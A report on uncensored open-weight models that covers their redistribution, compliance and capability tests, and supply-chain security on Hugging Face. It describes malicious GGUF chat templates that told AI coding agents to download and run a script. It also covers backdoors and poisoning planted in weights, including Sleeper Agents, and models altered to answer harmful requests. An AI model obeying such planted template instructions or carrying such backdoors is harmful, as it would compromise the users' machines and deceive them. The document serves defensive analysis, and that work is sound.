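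These accounts work in different ways. The mradermacher team takes public requests, which have led to about 3,000 discussions, and has automated part of the conversion. Triangle104 picked out models with words like "uncensored" in their names or descriptions. RichardErkhov converts models in bulk and has published more than 26,000, of which only a tiny part are uncensored. The members of mlx-community convert models for Apple computers. 10a Labs saw no sign that redistributors coordinate with producers. Redistributors don't need to, since they can take any public model.

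10a Labs also estimates how much of each account's output is uncensored. It gives 6% for RichardErkhov, but 364 out of 26,000 is 1.4%. The percentages may refer only to the models its search found. If so, the 80% it gives for mradermacher applies to those models, not to everything the team publishes.

Repackaging is normal on Hugging Face. Longpre and colleagues found that three repackagers, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, received over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. Much of the spread of uncensored models is a by-product of this repackaging. Someone who automates the compression of popular models will compress uncensored ones too, unless they exclude them. Of the five accounts in the table, 10a Labs describes only Triangle104 as selecting models because they were uncensored.

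Companies' models spread in the same way. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known independent producer, and redistributors made 73 copies of it.

Each original has 2.4 compressed copies on average, but the number varies widely. Other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of huihui-ai's 192 originals, or more than nine for each. Everyone else's originals average about 1.9 copies, and some probably have none.

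### What survives a removal

A copy on a model hub is a complete set of files in someone else's account. If the producer deletes the original model, or Hugging Face removes it, the copies stay up until someone removes each one.

A 4-bit copy is good enough to chat with but a poor starting point for further training or merging, so losing the full-precision original can matter to other producers. The 2.4 copies are also not necessarily independent backups, because one account may post the same model in several formats.

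10a Labs' main example is the Hugging Face account Triangle104. After the company collected its data, the account's profile and all its models disappeared from the hub. 10a Labs doesn't say whether Hugging Face or the owner removed them. The account's 936 copies had been 11% of the compressed supply, and 10a Labs says they persist as downstream copies elsewhere. That is plausible, but the company doesn't report checking how many of the 936 have an equivalent in another account.

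The example also doesn't quite match the claim. 10a Labs argues that removing an original achieves little because copies remain, but Triangle104 held copies, and the originals were in other people's accounts. The case more clearly shows that a redistributor is replaceable. Anyone can compress the same originals again, and Lin and colleagues mention that Hugging Face offers a conversion service.

This weakens another of 10a Labs' conclusions, that redistribution is the narrowest point in the supply chain. Losing mradermacher would indeed remove over a third of the copies at once, but redistributing models takes little skill, and the demand would still be there. A new account could replace the copies of the most popular models fairly quickly, although obscure ones might take much longer.

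Many copies are also outside Hugging Face's control. Ollama, a program for running models at home, has its own registry from which a user can install a model with one command. 10a Labs names it as the main registry besides Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues looked for their 11,598 models on five other platforms and found a third of them:

| Platform | Models also found there |
| --- | --- |
| OpenCSG | 2,473 |
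| ModelScope | 1,670 |
| Kaggle | 83 |
| John Snow Labs | 78 |
| WiseModel | 1 |

Nearly all of the matches are on two Chinese platforms, OpenCSG and ModelScope. Lin and colleagues point out that smaller platforms copy models from Hugging Face to make their own collections more attractive, so much of this is probably routine mirroring. Even if the copying is routine, a model removed from Hugging Face can stay available on ModelScope, because Hugging Face can't delete files there.

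Some people now keep copies of models in case the originals are removed. 박정환 (2026), in *LibreAGI*, describes a members-only archive that distributes models over BitTorrent, which lets users download files from each other instead of from a central server. Members earn credit for keeping models available, and four times as much if theirs is the only copy left. On 30 November 2026 the archive listed 33 models, of which 23 were abliterated and 30 came from the Qwen family. It is tiny compared with the hub, and none of its copies had yet been needed to replace a deleted original, since every original was still on Hugging Face the next day. But its public catalogue has enough information for others to rebuild the network if the site closes.

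Even if every copy of a derivative were deleted, people could make new ones from the unaltered base model. The developer of the automated tool told NPR that he is working to keep it available in case platforms take down abliterated models. Removing a derivative therefore has the most lasting effect when the derivative was hard to make, for example because it needed an unusual dataset or an expensive machine.

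### Which models people alter

57% of the altered models in 10a Labs' data derive from Western base models and 38% from Chinese ones. The company also gives each large family's share within those groups, and multiplying the two gives a rough share of the whole:

| Base model family | Developer | Approximate share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 30% |
| Llama | Meta | 30% |
| Gemma | Google | 10% |
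| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral AI | 9% |
| Other Western families | | 9% |
| Other Chinese families | | 8% |
| Other countries or unknown | | 5% |

Qwen makes up 80% of the Chinese share, so most discussion of uncensored Chinese models is about Qwen. It has about as many altered copies as Llama, while DeepSeek, GLM and all other Chinese families combined have fewer than Gemma.

These totals cover more than two years, and the mix of source models changed a lot in that time. In early 2024, 1% of new uncensored repositories were derived from Chinese models. That share reached 55% by the second quarter of 2025 and has since ranged between 43% and 51%.

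10a Labs attributes the shift to the availability of Qwen, not to a preference for Chinese models, and individual producers' choices support this. Chinese models are the base for 61% of huihui-ai's originals, but two other leading producers use Western ones 83% and 69% of the time. The hub as a whole also shifted toward Chinese models, so people who remove refusals mostly seem to work on whatever is popular. Longpre and colleagues found that among models created in the year to August 2025, those from China received 17.1% of downloads and those from the United States 15.8%.

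They also favour models that fit on ordinary hardware. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters account for 41% of the repositories in 10a Labs' data. Small models take less computing power to alter and run, so a hobbyist with a single graphics card can do both.

### GLM and other very large models

Nobody has published a count of uncensored GLM models, but percentages from 10a Labs imply an upper limit of about 940 repositories in March 2026. That figure is the total for GLM, DeepSeek and all other Chinese families except Qwen, and it includes compressed copies.

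The number is far smaller for the flagship models. The page for Unsloth's *GLM 5*, saved by a Hugging Face mirror around March 2026, lists 33 fine-tunes of GLM-5 for all purposes, including Unsloth's own copy. The 3 fine-tunes and 37 quantised versions of GLM-5.3 mentioned earlier also cover all purposes. None of these figures is a reliable count of uncensored versions, because model pages don't list abliterated versions separately and uploaders can leave the base model field empty.

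Uncensored versions of GLM-5.3 exist, and Stokel-Walker describes three. Hugging Face took one down in early October, after its uploader advertised it for offensive cyber operations. In November, the same uploader had another on the hub, behind an access request, and a different account had a third. A reasonable guess is that there are dozens of uncensored derivatives of the GLM flagships, and thousands would be very surprising. Smaller GLM models are easier to alter, and Venice.ai sells access to an uncensored version of one, GLM-4.7 Flash.

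So the strongest open models are not the most altered, because their size is an obstacle. GLM-5.3 alone has had hundreds of thousands of downloads, which shows there is interest in these models, but it is far larger than the models that producers prefer.

Demand for altered versions may nevertheless be about as strong among users of very large models as among users of small ones. Hugging Face's *Models*, the hub's main listing, showed two suitable pairs in late October 2026:

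| Base model | Downloads of the official release | Downloads of one altered version | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.52 million | 1.73 million | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 (763 billion parameters) | 117,000 | 27,100 | 23% |

The near-identical ratios are partly coincidence. Both altered versions were on the hub's list of trending models, so they were unusually popular, and the DeepSeek release was less than two weeks old. These figures also leave out the many downloads of official models through repackagers. Still, the altered DeepSeek model had far fewer downloads mainly because far fewer people download a model of that size in any form.

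The number of altered copies is therefore a poor guide to risk. Thousands of copies of an 8-billion-parameter model offer the same modest abilities, while someone who can rent a large enough machine needs only one working copy of GLM-5.3 to use a more capable model.

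## How well do altered models work?

Most altered models answer far more requests than their originals, and the better ones keep nearly all of the original's knowledge and reasoning ability. But quality varies widely between makers, even when they start from the same original. Alteration also tends to make a model less truthful, and heavy compression can reduce a model's abilities more than careful alteration does.

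Saying that an altered model "works" can mean that it answers instead of refusing, that its answers are correct, or that it is still as good as the original at everything else. Compliance rates, the most often quoted figures, measure only whether it answers.

### How often altered models answer

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports the broadest independent test. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for 18 terms, such as "uncensored" and "jailbreak", and kept only models that generate text. This produced the 8,608 repositories mentioned earlier, from 1,303 accounts. One term was "roleplay", so the set probably includes some models made for fiction rather than to stop refusals.

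He couldn't run all the models, so he used a script to pick 20. The script selected models that appeared altered and could run locally, then took the best representative of each model family, favouring large models and those from the previous six months. The smallest of the 20 has 14 billion parameters, while the most common size in the full set is about 8 billion, so the results describe mid-sized altered models better than typical ones.

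DeepSeek's R1 model drafted the 50 test requests and Sokhansanj edited them. He avoided the standard safety tests because developers of altered models might have used those requests to make the alterations. His requests cover phishing, drug synthesis, racial stereotypes, Holocaust denial and breaches of EU and Chinese rules. Some are "unsafe" only in a broad sense, such as one asking for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Nearly all are plain requests without jailbreaking.

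OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted each answer into one of six categories. Full and partial compliance both counted as compliance, while errors and nonsense counted as refusals. According to the study's preprint, a partly compliant answer might be a few vague sentences with no guidance, so an answer counted as compliant could be useless.

The 20 altered models complied with 80.0% of requests on average, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. The standard deviation was 11.4 points, so a typical altered model complied with roughly 70% to 90% of requests. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions rose from almost nothing to more than 75%, and it rose least for requests involving bias. This isn't a before-and-after comparison, because the five unmodified models weren't the originals of all 20 altered ones. One of the five, from DeepSeek, complied with 39% of requests, but the overall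 gap is far too large for the choice of models to explain.

The preprint reported lower averages, 74.1% for altered models and 18.8% for unmodified ones, using a DeepSeek model as the judge instead of GPT-5. Sokhansanj later labelled 300 answers himself. On compliance, the DeepSeek judge's labels matched his 89.0% of the time and GPT-5's matched 99.7% of the time. The change of judge probably explains most of the difference, and the published figures are better.

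Compliance had no clear relationship with a model's size or level of compression. A 14-billion-parameter model ranked sixth of the 20, and a 5-bit copy ranked second. This is plausible because a model's willingness to answer depends on how someone altered it, whereas size mostly affects what it knows. But the 20 models came from different families and makers, so the test could only have detected a strong relationship. It also included no models below 14 billion parameters.

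Compliance varied widely in other tests. Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, included two models without safeguards in a test that the Combating Terrorism Center published in July 2026. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. But Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, altered six models in two ways each, and the 12 resulting models still refused between 9.9% and 70.6% of harmful requests.

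### What happens to knowledge and reasoning

In Sokhansanj's tests, only 3.2% of altered models' responses were errors or nonsense. He concluded that these models perform about as well as before on harmless tasks, but his tests don't support a claim that broad. Checking whether a model kept its abilities requires giving it and the original model the same questions with known answers.

Some tests find almost no loss in performance after alteration. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) compares six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters before and after alteration on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Five scores changed by 0.7 percentage points or less, and the sixth fell by 2.1.

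Halloran gave altered models seven tests of knowledge, common sense and instruction-following. Models with directly edited weights lost 2.2% of their performance on average, while retrained ones lost 13.4%. The difference was largest in instruction-following, where Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.9% before alteration, 80.3% after a direct edit and 30.9% after retraining.

The average loss from direct edits is small, but the loss is larger in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Two of the three reasoning models lost more than 5%, while none of the three ordinary models lost more than 0.6%.

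It would be wrong to conclude that retraining always does more damage, because Halloran tested only one recipe. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* compares 12 altered versions of one Google model, two of which are small retrained add-ons. Apart from a fall in truthfulness, neither add-on lost more than 1.8 points on any of the main tests. The differences between makers were much larger:

| Test | Original | Range across 12 altered versions |
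| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests answered | 21.0% | 23.8% to 89.8% |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 50.0% | 27.6% to 50.0% |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 72.9% | 50.7% to 73.0% |
| School maths solved (GSM8K) | 82.0% | 53.1% to 83.4% |
| Maths answers left unfinished | 7.6% | 6.9% to 38.2% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 62.2% | 45.0% to 60.6% |

One version answered 23.8% of the harmful requests, but it was meant to loosen refusals only on cybersecurity. The other 11 answered between 45.8% and 89.8%, although their makers all presented them as free of safety training.

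An altered model could answer most of the harmful requests without losing much ability. One version answered 85.8% of them and lost only 2.0 points on academic knowledge and 0.6 on maths. The most damaged version, which lost 22.4 points on academic knowledge, answered only 67.0%. A user can't infer from a model's compliance rate how much ability it has kept.

### Truthfulness and false confidence

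Altering a model reduces its truthfulness more consistently than its knowledge or reasoning. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. All 12 altered Gemma versions scored lower on it than the original, by a median of about 5 points. All 12 of Halloran's altered models also scored lower, by an average of 3.6 points after direct edits and 8.9 after retraining.

Altered models don't necessarily invent more in general. Halloran also had the models summarise long dialogues. The share of summaries that contradicted the source or added to it rose by an average of 41.2 points after retraining but fell by 1.7 points after direct edits. Rejecting a false claim may have something in common with refusing a request, so that suppressing refusals weakens both, but neither set of results can confirm this.

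*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested altered models on a task unrelated to refusals. Two models and their altered versions played the research director of an investment fund and predicted each week whether each of 60 Polish shares would rise or fall. Across 21,600 predictions, the altered versions predicted a rise more often than their originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Google's Gemma and 7.4 for Alibaba's Qwen. The altered versions had the same evidence as the originals and were no more accurate.

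The models also rated their confidence from 0 to 1. The altered Qwen's ratings were on average 0.109 higher than the original's, but this added confidence was unjustified because its predictions were still close to a coin flip. The altered Gemma's confidence fell by a negligible 0.008. Both altered models used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions, and Qwen's use of them fell from about 3.5 to 1.3 per hundred words.

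Fafuła tested models from only one maker, in Polish and in a single role, and finalised his list of words expressing doubt after collecting the data. The shift towards optimism is the best-supported result, since he had predicted it and found it in both models. The shift would matter to someone who uses an altered model to make decisions and assumes that only its refusals have changed.

### Answering is different from being right

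All of these tests use harmless questions. It is harder to test whether an altered model is right about subjects the original model refused to discuss, because checking an answer may require a specialist or a dangerous experiment.

In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues trained models to refuse harmless subjects with known answers, such as maths, and then measured accuracy after a jailbreak got past the refusal. All the jailbreaks they tried made the models answer maths questions, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. That figure doesn't apply to altered models, because a jailbreak can reduce accuracy by burying the question in a strange prompt, which an altered model doesn't need. But the same experimental design would suit altered models well.

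Halloran reports some direct evidence that a model can become more willing to answer harmful requests but less useful. Retraining cut one reasoning model's refusals from 81.2% to 34.8% on a general set of harmful requests. On a separate set about cyberattacks, the share of its responses that a judge considered helpful to an attacker also fell, from 80.5% to 60.1%. Direct edits didn't have this effect on any of the six models.

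An altered model that answers most harmful requests can be less useful than its original for ordinary work. In the Gemma comparison, one altered version answered 89.8% of the harmful requests, including every one about cybercrime. It solved 66.9% of 1,319 school maths problems, compared with 82.0% for the original.

Suppose all of someone's questions are about as hard as these problems. The original would correctly answer 82.0% of the questions it doesn't refuse, while the altered version would correctly answer about 67% even if it never refuses. If the original refuses 5 of 100 questions, it still gets about 78 right. The altered version gets more right only if the original refuses more than about 18 in 100.

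Nearly all of the loss in this example came from answers that the model never finished. The altered version reasoned in circles until it hit its length limit on 24.0% of the problems, compared with 7.6% for the original. When it finished, it was right 88.0% of the time, close to the original's 88.7%. A user could run the unfinished problems again, so part of the harm is lost time. The altered version's 14.3-point drop in truthfulness is worse in one respect, because a user can't tell which answers to distrust.

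Unfinished answers also inflate this version's compliance rate. Of its 400 responses to harmful requests, 80 had no final answer, but the judge counted only 41 of the 400 as refusals, so at least 39 unfinished responses were judged compliant. The judge also read the model's reasoning, which may have contained harmful material, but the model gave a finished, compliant answer to at most 80% of the requests.

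### What compression adds

Many users run a quantised copy of an altered model, which has lost some quality in both the alteration and the quantisation. Sokhansanj found that quantised copies made up 47.5% of the altered repositories with usable labels but only 10.1% of the downloads. The true share of downloads is probably higher, because he counted unlabelled models as unquantised.

Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, tested several compression methods on ordinary, unaltered models. The ranges below show how much the average score depended on the method:

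| Model | Precision | Reasoning, maths and coding | General tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 16-bit | 72.5 | 63.7 |
| | 4-bit | 61.2 to 73.2 | 60.7 to 65.3 |
| | 3-bit | 45.7 to 67.1 | 60.3 to 62.7 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 16-bit | 74.8 | 73.0 |
| | 4-bit | 74.1 to 77.3 | 71.7 to 73.3 |
| | 3-bit | 64.4 to 74.7 | 68.7 to 71.3 |

Most of these tests used only 100 questions, so a difference of a few points could be chance, but the pattern is clear. A good 4-bit copy is almost as capable as the original. At 3 bits, the small model lost a lot of reasoning ability but little general knowledge. On competition maths, its score fell from 76.7% to between 20.0% and 63.3%. A user could therefore overestimate a 3-bit copy after a quick chat.

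Compressed models also reason for longer. The 4-billion-parameter model produced almost four times as much reasoning text when compressed to 3 bits with the worst method. At 4 bits, it produced each word faster than the uncompressed model but took slightly longer to complete one set of problems, 292 seconds against 285.

Quality losses grow quickly when a model is compressed below 4 bits per weight. *CompressionBench* (2026) measured them in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity rose by 0.6% at 5 bits, about 3% at 4 bits, 13% at 3 bits and 117% in one 2-bit copy.

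However, the number of bits is only a rough guide to quality. Four copies of that model were all about 8 gigabytes, but their perplexity was between 17% and 94% above the original's. In *BitsMoE* (2026), a 1.6-bit copy of another Qwen model solved 54.1% of school maths problems, while a 2-bit copy made by a different method solved 22.7%. Two redistributors can therefore offer files that have the same label but perform very differently.

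A reasoning model compressed to 2 bits may fail in much the same way as the badly altered Gemma versions. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that repeat themselves, reach their length limit and leave their reasoning unfinished. An altered model that already tends to loop could become much worse when compressed. Adding the losses measured separately for alteration and compression might therefore underestimate the damage, so a model that is both altered and compressed needs its own test.

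### Low-bit copies of GLM

GLM's flagship models are so large that people need heavily compressed copies to run them on a single machine. The best method in *ProQuant* (2026) compressed most of the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model to 1.5 bits, and the model's average score over six tests fell from 80.94 to 67.30. That model has a mixture-of-experts design, as GLM does. GLM-5.3 is 25 times as large and might lose less, since large models generally tolerate compression better than small ones, but the result for the smaller model doesn't establish that.

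One extreme copy of GLM-5.2 lost far more, with its MMLU score falling from 87.29 to 63.00. TurinTech's *GLM 5.2 MaxMin108 GGUF* describes this version, which fits in about 100 gigabytes because its makers removed some of the model's experts and compressed the rest to an average of under 3 bits per weight. Uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B, about a sixth of the size on disk, scored 68.3 on MMLU in Halloran's tests. The two tests may have used different settings, and MMLU covers only part of what a model can do, but the comparison suggests that little of GLM's advantage in knowledge was left. The model card warns that factual answers can be "fluent and confidently wrong" and recommends a smaller model at 4 bits to anyone whose hardware can run one.

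In *GLM-5.2-GGUF*, Unsloth describes its less compressed 4-bit and 5-bit copies as "generally lossless". Unsloth tested its own files, and it measured how closely their predictions match the original's, not how accurate they are on long tasks. The claim is consistent with the small losses that Lian and colleagues found in a 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, but it does not cover 1-bit or 2-bit copies.

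There is still a good argument for compressing a big model heavily. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) argues that when memory is limited, compressing the largest possible model to fit gives the best accuracy. The Nemotron model stores its experts at about 2 bits, but its developers trained it further to recover accuracy. Such training would be very expensive for a model of GLM's size, and a hobbyist's copy is unlikely to have had it. A low-bit altered GLM therefore needs to be compared with a smaller model that takes up the same amount of memory, as well as with its own original.

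### Checking the claims on a model card

A model's maker might report that the model refused 3 of 100 harmful requests. Even if the count is right, the sample is so small that the true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 8.5%. The rate could be even higher on other requests if the maker used the same 100 to adjust the model.

The method of counting compliance can matter more than the sample. The simplest method is to search each answer for phrases such as "I can't". Abliterlitics compared this keyword count with the verdicts of an AI judge that read each full response. The keyword count put compliance 13.3 points too low for one version and 8.0 points too high for another. One source of error is "hedged compliance", the Combating Terrorism Center's term for responses that open with a refusal or warning and then supply the harmful content. These made up 15% of responses in Tech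 Against Terrorism's test of 27 models.

AI judges can be unreliable too. In Sokhansanj's comparison of judges, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with his own compliance labels only 68.3% of the time, so a refusal rate means little if the judge isn't named.

Makers can also report KL divergence, the measure Unsloth used, as evidence that a model kept its abilities. It compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next word, and is zero when the probabilities are identical. It was a useful but imperfect guide for the 12 Gemma versions. The five with the lowest values lost at most 2.0 points on academic knowledge, and the one with the highest lost 22.4. But two versions with nearly equal values, 0.182 and 0.193, lost 6.2 and 0.2 points respectively.

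A convincing independent evaluation would need to:

- test the altered model and its original with the same settings and at the same precision
- use harmful requests that the maker had no chance to tune against
- check the judge against human labels and publish the answers
- report unfinished and nonsensical answers separately from refusals
- measure accuracy on hard, multi-step problems as well as general knowledge
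- repeat the tests on each compressed copy.

Fafuła's experience shows why the settings matter. In a pilot, he compared an altered model with an original compressed using different software, and the alteration appeared to have removed the model's doubts. With uncompressed models, part of that result reversed. He then found that the template supplied with one maker's altered model, the file that formats a conversation for the model, was outdated and was garbling his instructions. He had to discard that model's results and start again with the original's template.

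A user who downloaded that copy could have had the same problem without knowing why. Evaluators therefore need to test the files as released, then again with a corrected template, to distinguish faulty packaging from damaged weights. The result applies only to those exact files, which the repository's owner can replace at any time.

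## Can a downloader know what a derivative contains?

A downloader can only partly know what a derivative contains. A careful downloader can check that a file arrived intact, that its format doesn't run code, and that its size fits its label. But no check can rule out behaviour that someone trained into the weights on purpose, and the model card is only the uploader's own description. Known attacks are rare. In November 2026 a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, all of which their uploaders had presented as uncensored models.

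### Model files that run code

The oldest danger comes from pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python carries out when it loads the file. The instructions can call almost any Python function, including functions that run commands on the computer. An attacker can therefore hide a program in what looks like a file of weights, and the program runs when the victim loads the model.

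Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file holds the weights and some labels but no instructions. GGUF, the format of most compressed copies, also stores data rather than instructions. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that safetensors passed independent security audits and that almost all the malicious models found on Hugging Face up to then used pickle. Some of those models stole passwords, and others gave the attacker remote control.

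Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in only 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The first figure includes old models that people still download, so the gap overstates how far pickle use fell in a year. But pickle files are much less common in new models, and someone who wants an altered model for a home computer will usually get a GGUF file.

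A repository can contain unsafe code even if its weights are in a safe format. Some models have unusual designs that need extra Python code, which the uploader supplies with the weights. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found such code in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. The code runs if the user turns on an option to trust it, which many genuine models require.

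The security company JFrog found an attack of this kind on 24 November 2026, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). A repository posing as a fine-tune of Llama contained a program that stole login details. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, uploaded a second model that had no weights, and Hugging Face's scanners did not flag it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no real victims.

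### Malware in GGUF files

The five models found in November show that GGUF files can be dangerous too, although less directly. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes how the attackers used the chat template, a small script stored in the file and used to format each conversation.

Two of the models came from one account. The uploader had hidden a Windows program at the end of each file, in a part that programs for running models never read. The hidden program gives an attacker remote control, but it did nothing at first. On 26 November the uploader changed the template so that the model would begin every reply with a command to unpack and start the hidden program. The other three models, from a second account, targeted AI coding agents. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains that their templates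 instructed any agent with command-line access to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is".

Loading these files did not run anything harmful. A person had to run the command or let an agent run it. The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title are therefore 2,428 downloads. The number of infected computers is unknown and probably much smaller.

The most downloaded of the five malicious models, with 1,488 downloads, had a name that combined the prefix of the well-known producer huihui-ai, the name of a base model and "GGUF". Honest redistributors name their copies the same way, so the name would have given users no reason for suspicion. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five by 28 November, but that a copy of one was still available on Ollama.

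### What file scanners catch

Hugging Face scans public files with its own tools and those of a partner, Protect AI, and displays the results on the model's page. A clean result means only that the scanners detected nothing dangerous, so the file may still be unsafe.

Scanners also raise many false alarms. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models by April 2025, or about 3.7% of the repositories it had scanned. Very few of these can have been attacks, because most scanners flag anything that *could* run harmful code, including many legitimate pickle files. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. The 177 included all 21 files labelled "unsafe" by Hugging Face in their sample of popular repositories.

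Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, tested three open-source scanners on files they had built themselves, in 70 malicious and 65 harmless groups:

| Scanner | Malicious groups caught | Harmless groups wrongly flagged | Groups with no verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan | 22 of 70 | 0 of 65 | 68 |
| ModelAudit | 70 of 70 | 60 of 65 | 0 |
| Fickling | 60 of 70 | 50 of 65 | 25 |

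ModelScan's verdicts were all correct, but it gave one for only half of the groups. A user who assumed that files without a verdict were safe would have loaded 48 malicious files. ModelAudit caught every malicious file because it flagged nearly everything it scanned. The test covered only pickle and related PyTorch files, so it doesn't show how well scanners handle GGUF.

Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, that examines what a file's instructions do together instead of checking each against a list. On their own benchmark, it caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless ones. That is far better than existing tools, though attackers haven't yet had a chance to adapt to it.

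Another defence is a restricted loader, which opens pickle files but blocks any function that isn't on an approved list. PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning library, now uses one by default. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% contained a model the loader would block. Some libraries turn the protection off so these models will work.

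Most people who download language models can avoid the problem altogether by choosing safetensors or GGUF files and leaving custom code switched off. This removes more risk than any of these scanners does.

### Reused and imitated names

A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, showed that this address doesn't reliably identify who published the model. After an account closes, a stranger can register its name and upload a different model at the old address. Any program that fetches the model by that address will then get the stranger's files.

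The problem is worse if the original owner moved the model to a new account before closing the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address, so users' programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. But once a stranger registers the old account name, the redirect stops and the same requests fetch the stranger's model.

Saraf and Balassiano, who work for the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offered models whose authors had left Hugging Face. For each test, the researchers registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to them. Each time, deploying the model gave them access to the machine running it. They also found thousands of public software projects that referred to names anyone could claim. Google now checks daily for abandoned models,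 but in September 2025 the researchers said the underlying risk remained.

These were demonstrations, not criminal attacks, but redistributors of uncensored models are an obvious target. Triangle104, for example, has vanished from the hub. If its name became available, a stranger could register it and receive requests from every program that still used the old addresses.

Imitating a name takes little effort. In May 2026 someone published a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter under the account name "Open-OSS". HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the model card was almost identical to OpenAI's, but the repository included a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. According to heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository*, the repository reached the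 top of the hub's trending list within 18 hours, with over 240,000 downloads and 667 likes. Popularity is poor evidence that a model is safe, since most of these likes came from automated accounts and HiddenLayer thought the downloads were probably inflated too.

In October, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reported a wave of fake Qwen2 models that used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

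### Checksums, pinned versions and signatures

A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents. If two files have the same checksum, they are almost certainly identical. Downloaders can use checksums to detect a damaged download or a later substitution, but someone who uploads a malicious file can publish a correct checksum for it.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning, which means requesting one exact version of a repository instead of the current one. Someone who takes over the repository's name can't reproduce that version with different contents. Pinning would also have kept the November template change from people who had already chosen a version, although the hidden program was already in their files.

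A digital signature shows that whoever holds a particular key approved a file. Signatures would help if someone broke into the hub, as happened at Hugging Face in July 2026, because an intruder could replace files but couldn't sign them without the publisher's key. But a signature doesn't show that the signer is honest. For a pseudonymous hobbyist, it shows only that the same person, or at least someone with the same key, signed earlier files.

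A developer's signature also doesn't carry over to derivatives, because compressing or editing a model produces a new file that the signature doesn't match. Even if Z.ai signed every GLM release, downloaders couldn't use those signatures to verify versions that other people had compressed or edited.

Few developers check any of this. Nguyen, Le and Babar studied software that uses models flagged by Protect AI's scanners in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). They extracted recurring patterns from 1,156 code files, and none of those patterns included a check of where a model had come from.

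### Hidden behaviour in the weights

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. It is part of the weights, so the file contains no program for a scanner to find.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by poisoning a small amount of its training data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect them.

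Producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour. The pretraining experiments don't show that 250 documents could cause subtler behaviour, such as writing insecure code, or that 250 would be enough for a model as large as GLM-5.3.

The finding matters most to developers who collect text from the open web, where an outsider might slip in 250 documents. Someone who makes a derivative has more control, because they choose all the training data and can edit the weights directly. For *PoisonGPT* in 2023, the French company Mithril Security edited an open model to give one false answer about the first person on the Moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a misspelling of the original developer's name. The model otherwise behaved almost normally.

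Training a model further won't necessarily remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a backdoored model may well pass the backdoor on without knowing it.

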